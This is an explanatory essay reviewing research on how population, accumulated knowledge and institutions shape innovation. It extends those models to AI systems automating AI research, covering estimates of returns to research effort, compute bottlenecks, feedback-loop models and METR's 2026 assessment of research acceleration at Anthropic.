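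There is still good reason to doubt that many copies of a model would produce many different ideas. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies with the same prompt write different sentences, but most of those sentences may still use the river metaphor. The 617 answers that offered a single metaphor were about as varied as if they had been split evenly between two metaphors. But metaphors are very different from research ideas, and Schaeffer's team found that changing the prompt, which takes much less compute than training a new model, reliably made answers more varied.

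Shared errors are a more serious problem than shared metaphors. Suppose five copies of a model each get 20 percent of questions wrong and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the other four copies add false confidence but no accuracy. Human experts also share errors, but they have had different teachers and experiences.

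Using different models could help, but the evidence so far is weak. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. Many of the mixed teams combined strong models with weak ones, so we can't tell from these results how well equally capable models with different training could do together.

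### Henrich on AI and collective learning

Henrich's work on collective brains suggests that larger populations innovate more. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the idea that, by that logic, billions of connected AI systems would transform the world. He pointed out that they could copy everything they know, communicate without words and grow in number almost without limit. Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", but said he had no strong opinions about how far this would go.

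Henrich's doubts were mostly about variety. Many human innovations began when somebody made a mistake in copying something and got a better result. Others came from chance meetings. Henrich mentioned research on Silicon Valley that found companies cite one another's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to try new things. He worried that a system of very similar AIs might have too few such accidents and shocks. He also thought people had an advantage because there are things they care about and want to invent. He was more interested in using AI to help human groups solve problems.

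Patel suggested that AI could make variety easier to use. Nobody knows how to reproduce the culture of a successful company such as SpaceX, but if its staff were AI systems, someone could copy the whole company a thousand times and give each copy a different problem, then do the same with a rival that worked differently. Henrich found this interesting, but warned that an exact copy might not work ten years later, when everything around it had changed, and said that keeping many different versions could solve this.

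The remedy experiment gives a rough idea of how many separate teams would be enough. Suppose there are two promising lines of research and each team chooses one. If three teams are equally likely to choose either line, the chance that they all choose the same one is 25 percent, which matches the experiment, where this happened in three of 12 groups. If copies of an AI prefer one line as strongly as the models preferred the river, about 80 percent of the time, the chance rises to 52 percent. With ten such teams, it falls to about 11 percent. A developer can therefore partly make up for the similarity between copies by running more teams, as long as the teams don't share their results too early. But if the copies never think of the second line, adding teams won't help, and somebody else will have to suggest it.

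## Why human innovation gets harder

In the experiments on group size, researchers chose the number of people and gave them all the same task. Over centuries, however, better technology feeds more people, who can invent more, and each invention gives later inventors something to build on. Both effects should keep speeding up innovation. But each generation has more to learn than the last, and people tend to find the easiest ideas first. The pace of human innovation depends on which of these effects are stronger.

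### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a hundred farmers will use it or a million. A larger population therefore gets more use from each invention, and it also contains more potential inventors. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history on these observations.

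In its simplest version, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the population, p:

growth rate of technology = δ × p

Here δ is how much each person adds to the rate. The model's other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until it has used up the extra food that better technology provides. Because land is fixed, doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people:

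growth rate of population = 3 × δ × p

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Von Foerster extrapolated this kind of curve and found that it would reach infinity in November 2026, but Kremer expected population growth to slow. Technology eventually improves faster than families can grow, so people become richer, and richer people tend to have fewer children.

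The estimates Kremer used fit this pattern fairly well. World population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from AD 1 to 1600. Growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Over the whole period, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

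The early figures are the weakest part of this evidence. Kremer had only four estimates from a million years ago to 10,000 BC, and all his estimates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology instead of censuses. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in the data after 200 BC alone. But without a correction for the uneven lengths of the periods, the relationship stopped being statistically significant several times, including during the decline of Rome and after the Black Death. The much larger modern figures influence that version of the test most. Garfinkel's doubts about a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution therefore apply here too.

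Even accurate figures would not prove that larger populations caused faster invention. Technology might have accelerated by itself, and population might merely have followed. Kremer calculated that, to match the data, technology's growth rate would then have to rise with the cube of its level, so doubling technology would make it grow eight times faster. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate came nowhere near rising eightfold. This rules out one simple alternative, but a series of separate causes, such as writing or laws that rewarded inventors, could still explain the acceleration.

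### Regions cut off by rising seas

Comparing modern countries cannot test the model, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians could use technology from all over the world. He needed populations that could not learn from one another. Several regions became isolated around 10,000 BC, when the last ice age ended and rising seas flooded the land bridges between them.

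If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, so they should have progressed faster and become more densely populated by about 1500, when European voyages restored contact. The table compares Kremer's estimates for 1500 with the model's predictions. He chose δ to reproduce the Old World figure, so only the other three predictions test the model.

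| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer also ranked the regions by technology and got the same order as for land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, has about 680 square kilometres of land, and its people died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Including the island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

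The ranking is better evidence than the predicted densities. The model's predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. The model also requires a δ about six times as high as Kremer's population data imply, and it is so sensitive to δ that a value just 1 percent higher would make the Old World's population infinite before 1500.

Four or five regions are also a small sample, and they differed not only in size but also in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Tasmania's place at the bottom depends partly on claims about lost tools that archaeologists dispute. The test supports the idea that large, connected populations innovate faster, but it cannot measure how much faster.

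### What each generation has to learn

Many inventions depend on earlier ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody could invent jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or transistors before someone had discovered electricity. A project that requires ten discoveries in sequence takes at least ten steps, even if thousands of people work on each.

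People also have to learn many of these steps in order. Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* compares the history of mathematics with what British students learn. At ages five to seven, they study arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars had by about 2000 BC. They reach algebra at 11 to 14 and Newton's calculus at 16 to 18. According to Mesoudi, even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900.

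Mesoudi simulated what happens when learning takes up more and more of each lifetime. Everyone had 1,000 units of effort. Copying a trait from the previous generation took 5 units, trying to invent one took 10, and nobody could acquire a trait without first learning all the ones it built on. Someone who inherited 50 traits used 250 units learning them and had enough left for 75 attempts at something new. Someone who inherited 190 had enough left for only five. Progress stopped near 200 traits, when learning used up all the available effort.

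Larger populations found better traits but could not raise this ceiling, because having more neighbours did not give anyone more time to learn. Each step had 100 possible traits, about half of them useless. Adding people stopped helping at a population of about 100 when learners could pick the best trait at every step, and at about 1,000 when they copied everything from the most successful person, including mistakes.

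Some inventions, such as printing, make learning or inventing easier. In chemistry, for example, a method for making one new substance often works for many others. Mesoudi ran a version of his model in which learning and inventing both became easier as knowledge grew. Knowledge accumulated slowly for a long time, rose steeply, and levelled off once learning and inventing could get no easier. Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time and still reach a limit. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made a similar argument about scientific papers, whose number doubled every 10 to 15 years.

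Easier access to knowledge can have a drawback, though. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2025) added a perfect recommendation algorithm to Mesoudi's model. It offered each learner the best available next trait for 1 unit instead of 5. Learners who used it for everything reached the most advanced traits, but those who also copied their neighbours got the highest payoffs. When each person had only about one neighbour, the best share of recommendations was around 70 percent.

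Real people can also avoid Mesoudi's ceiling by specialising. His simulated inventors had to learn the whole sequence themselves, whereas an engineer can work on engines without knowing how to make steel. But each person who specialises can do less alone.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs of this in American patents. He found that the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, with increases in all 36 technology categories he examined. Inventors working alone also became less likely to move between fields, and the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.

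The ages are less certain than the team sizes. Jones could find dates of birth for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. He also restricted the analysis to people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, since older people might have had patents before the records began. But his separate research on Nobel laureates and major inventors, which Mesoudi describes, also found a rise in age. The age at which they were most likely to make a great advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Productivity after 40 declined similarly in both years, so the rise came from starting later.

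Jones also compared fields by how much earlier work lay behind each patent. In fields with more accumulated knowledge, teams were larger and inventors were more specialised, but the inventors did not start inventing any later. He suggests that few people would choose a field that demanded more years of study for the same income, so inventors in these fields study for about as long as everyone else but learn a narrower part of the subject.

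### The easiest ideas first

Discoveries may also get harder even for someone who already knows all earlier work. If people pick the easiest problems first, the rest will take more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether research had become less productive in a range of industries, products and firms. They divided the rate of progress by the number of researchers, adjusted for what researchers cost.

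Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher is less than an eighteenth as productive. Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every case they studied. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up from the same year, by Boeing and Hünermund, that applied their method outside the United States.

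The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense, and one more doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones together. If productivity is measured by added density, today's researchers are more than a million times as productive as those of the early 1970s.

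Both ways of counting are valid, but percentages are usually more relevant to a feedback loop because they show how long the next doubling will take. Whether innovation has become "harder" depends on the measure. Researchers now achieve far more in absolute terms than their predecessors did, but each doubling takes more researchers than the last.

New problems can also lead to new ideas that are easy to find. People who had nearly exhausted the possibilities of the sailing ship could start again with steam. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) simulated societies in which both technologies and the problems people wanted to solve could change. More complex problems offered greater rewards, but a society lost resources when its technology did not fit its problems. If the technology and the problems were equally complex, a society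 whose technology fitted only half its problems had nothing left to invest.

Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Growth continued without limit only when problems and technologies became more complex together, with enough random change to open up new problems and enough selection to keep the technology useful. The model is too abstract for estimating how likely real societies were to succeed, but it shows that new problems do not guarantee continued growth.

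### The research equation

Economists often combine the forces that speed up and slow down research in one equation:

g = δ·L^λ·A^(−b)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 percent faster.

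The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. If b is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. Having more ideas to combine makes b smaller, while having more to learn and fewer easy discoveries left makes it larger, so b reflects the net effect. Kremer's simplest model is the special case in which everybody counts as a researcher, λ is 1 and b is 0.

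If b is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows down. For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^b, which means that the workforce must grow at the rate

n = b × g / λ

Kremer estimated both exponents by assuming that technology improves by 2 percent a year in modern economies while population grows by 1 percent, and that the model also fits earlier history. In the notation used here, his estimates were 1.2 for λ and 0.6 for b. With these values, if the workforce stopped growing, technological progress would slow from 2 percent a year to 1.25 percent after 50 years and about 0.9 percent after 100.

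A λ above 1 means that people become more inventive as the population grows, for instance because they can specialise. This is possible for whole populations over thousands of years, but less plausible when an established field adds researchers. If λ were only 0.6, the workforce would have to grow by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent to sustain the same progress.

The ratio of b to λ can vary widely between fields. If the workforce behind Moore's law grew 18-fold over 25 doublings, each doubling needed about 12 percent more researchers than the last. That gives a ratio of about 0.17, compared with 0.5 in Kremer's estimate for the whole economy. Chip research therefore became harder quite slowly relative to its progress, and its workforce grew so much because there were so many doublings.

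### Hard problems or inefficient science?

We can infer the ratio of b to λ from the figures for Moore's law, but not the value of either. The problems may have become much harder, with just enough additional researchers to solve them, or they may have become only a little harder while most of the additional researchers contributed little. Yudkowsky favours an explanation of the second kind, in which human science makes poor use of extra people because of its institutions and the slowness of human communication.

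One of Yudkowsky's examples is Intel, which did not double its number of researchers to try to produce new chips twice as fast. It could have afforded to, though not easily, since research and development already took about 17 percent of its sales. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make, so more people working at once would not bring them much sooner. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In either case, λ would be below 1 even with perfect institutions.

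Scarce equipment can have the same effect. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so doubling the number of astronomers would mostly lengthen the queue. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that in most fields researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment.

To see how much the answer matters, suppose chip density doubles every two years today and the industry went back to its early-1970s number of researchers. The table shows how long the next doubling would take under three values of λ that fit the historical figures equally well.

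| Value of λ | What it means | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every extra researcher helped fully, and problems became much harder | 36 years |
| 0.5 | Extra researchers helped less, and problems became somewhat harder | 8.5 years |
| 0 | Extra researchers added nothing, and problems became no harder | 2 years |

When the workforce and the level of technology rise together, as they did in chip research, their effects are hard to separate. The best evidence would therefore come from sudden changes in the number of researchers caused by something unrelated to the field's promise, such as a war or a budget cut. If the rate of progress soon changed almost in proportion to the number of researchers, λ would be close to 1. If it hardly changed, the field was probably using its people badly or waiting for results that more people could not speed up.

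Comparing new and old fields of similar size would also help. If ideas get harder to find, researchers in a new field should make faster progress than those in an old one with the same kind of funding, journals and universities. If institutions are the main problem, the age of the field should matter much less. People tend to start new fields where they already expect quick results, though, which could bias the comparison.

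Changes in communication offer a weaker test. Email and the internet let scientists share results much faster, yet Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell over the same decades. This counts against slow communication as the main cause, unless worse institutions or harder problems cancelled out the benefit. It is weaker evidence about how slowly people absorb new research, since a paper sent by email can still take a week to understand.

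Benjamin Jones's comparison of fields is some evidence that accumulated knowledge matters separately from institutions, because teams were larger in fields where inventors had more earlier work to build on. But it does not show that the remaining problems are harder in themselves. Part of the difficulty is that every human researcher is born knowing nothing and has to spend decades learning what others already know. That delay would largely disappear if researchers could copy their knowledge to one another.

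## Feedback when the researchers are software

In the research equation, g = δ·L^λ·A^(−b), the number of human researchers (L) depends on births, schools and budgets. If AI systems do the research, L depends directly on the technology they are improving. A developer that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips.

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and L is proportional to A, which here means the efficiency of AI software. The equation becomes

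g = c × A^(λ − b)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while harder problems divide it by 2^b. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than b and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually write this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ / b

When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If r is above 1, a doubling of effort adds more AI researchers than the next doubling of efficiency requires. The table shows two cases with λ = 0.6, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

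| | b = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | b = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less time | 11% more time |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

Even when r is below 1, software in this example becomes a thousand times more efficient in just over eight years. How sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and b, which r doesn't determine. If both exponents in the first case were half as large, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only 3 percent less time than the last.

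Kremer's model of history contains a similar loop between population and technology, but that loop worked through births. Even when it grew fastest, the human population took about 35 years to double, and each new person had to grow up and learn before inventing anything. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

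Human brains also hardly changed while populations grew, so a larger population meant more minds of the same kind. AI systems may become better researchers as well as more numerous, and the equation can include this only if we know how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is right, counting AI researchers will understate what better ones can do.

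### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's baseline, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of the unrounded figures, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

Other estimates come from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Forethought published *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Epoch AI published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli compares their results with an estimate from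 computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in particular fields | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
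| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly judges that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

The data are weak. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also mostly measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run them. Many estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true r could be higher. Tadepalli found that estimates of efficiency growth differ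 more than tenfold. With the same figure for staff growth, the lowest estimate implies an r of about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4.

Even if r were known precisely, the pace would remain uncertain because it also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for b. With those values and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 is doubtful for an established field. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

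These calculations assume that AI systems can do every research task. If some tasks still need people, they will eventually hold back the rest, however many AI researchers there are. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency improves fast enough and the share of tasks that need people also shrinks fast enough. Simulations that drew values from the published ranges met both conditions 49 percent of the time, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

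*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how much improvements in AI increase research effort while people are still involved. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By its figures, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and research effort must double to keep the next doubling on schedule. Each point therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive. The paper roughly estimates the actual gain at 9 percent per point, based on gains that AI companies report for their engineers. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50 percent, though the paper adds that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

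### Computing power for experiments

A growing human population could build more workshops and laboratories, but a software-only loop adds researchers without adding chips. These researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. The fixed supply of chips matters less if more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a common formula, with equal weight on computing power (K) and research labour (L), total research effort is

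effort = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and computing power stays the same.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

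If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. The loop could then keep speeding up only if b were negative, meaning that research became easier as technology improved. If σ is above 1, the condition for the loop to keep speeding up is again that r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, as we would expect if computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. The estimate of σ was 2.58.

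But AI models also became much larger. If a company's research computing and its largest models both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

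Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training their models. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10 percent of the computing power for research and development.

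Davidson has argued against treating computing power as a decisive obstacle. In a paper with Chan and colleagues, he suggests that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, choose methods that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu's model helps show how much this would have to achieve. If tests at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many, but this would be a one-time gain, and a workforce that kept growing would eventually run short of experiments again. Extrapolation from small tests would have to keep improving to remove the bottleneck permanently.

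### Ideas that work best at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if good ideas look unimpressive at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from small language models trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced the LSTM. To reach an easy performance target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much.

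Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the computing power of leading models in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data produced 88 percent of that gain, counted in doublings, and the benefits of both changes grew with scale. At small scale, all the other changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

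*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study of published models, found that changes in how performance improves with scale contributed very little to progress. Gundlach and colleagues had the advantage of testing the designs directly, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their result for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation.

If they are right, even the rate of past progress depends on the baseline. If a developer kept one modern design and trained ever larger models with it, efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs of the same scale. It wouldn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the design would be unchanged.

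This is a problem for estimates of r, because most of them come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. If that growth stopped, transformers would keep the advantage they have at today's scale, but it would no longer increase. The r of about 0.1 counts only the gains that do not depend on scale, and is probably too pessimistic, because researchers with a fixed number of chips could still discover designs that work better at their current scale. But they might need large experiments to recognise those designs, which supports the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

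### Waiting for results

Some steps take time however many researchers and chips are available. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of these, since they can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

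"Generation time" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, each doubling of chip speed halves the time the next one takes. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, when chip speed would become infinite.

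If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 45 months, and after that speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. The minimum prevents infinite growth but still allows very fast growth, so Ord's mathematics is a strong objection to literal predictions of infinity but a weak one to a takeoff that lasts months. Growth could even keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

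Ord thinks a minimum is likely. Changing the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably stop producing gains unless the slower ones also advanced.

Yudkowsky has considered a similar objection, that a mind which thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait for experiments. He replies that thought can partly replace experiments, because someone with more time to think can learn more from each result. Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100 days to about 20, a fivefold gain. If the extra thought also made three-quarters of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take about five days. Almost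 all of that time would still be waiting, so speeding up thought further would hardly help.

### A model with delay and rising difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these limits in one model. It resembles models of epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one other. The equivalent number for AI research is

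R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment. σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder, and in this model it is not the elasticity of substitution. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

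When L is proportional to A, a corresponds to λ and b to σ, so R equals r if no benefit is lost. With an r of 1.2, losing 20 percent of the benefit would reduce R to 0.96 and keep the loop from amplifying itself.

In this model, more chips or human researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also look like ordinary progress at first. The delay before an improvement benefits later research limits how fast its effects can grow. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effects can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research is done in between.

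Burtsev also assumes that progress becomes harder as a method of building AI approaches its limits. R then falls below 1 before the method reaches those limits, so the self-amplifying period is temporary. A major scientific discovery could move the limits and start another such period.

The table shows how long it would take to reach human-level AI, and then AI far beyond it, for different values of a. All the scenarios with feedback use a six-month delay.

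| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to AI far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Only the strongest feedback produces a takeoff that lasts months. That takeoff is shorter than the six-month delay, so improvements made during it come too late to speed it up, and earlier ones must be driving it. Burtsev chose the values of a to illustrate different possibilities, not because data supported them. The 24 years in the first row come from expert surveys, and the positions of the two levels of ability are also assumptions.

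The model also allows for several developers who learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. If they stopped sharing, the number would fall to 0.7.

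## What AI laboratories show so far

Every model of feedback depends on an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, and for years outsiders could only guess at this. In late 2026, Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its internal data, OpenAI released some figures, and Google DeepMind reported on its pace of progress. These disclosures cover a period when AI systems did much of the work but people still directed it, so they are evidence about an early, partly human version of the feedback loop.

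### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

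According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

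Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine the benchmark results but have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

The benchmark results come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

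When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models, whose research abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

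METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would still have risen to about 1.2 times that level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80 percent figure are redacted.

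METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A less obvious one could still exist, and outsiders cannot check the analysis behind this finding. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. How close the figure was to two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*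 (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

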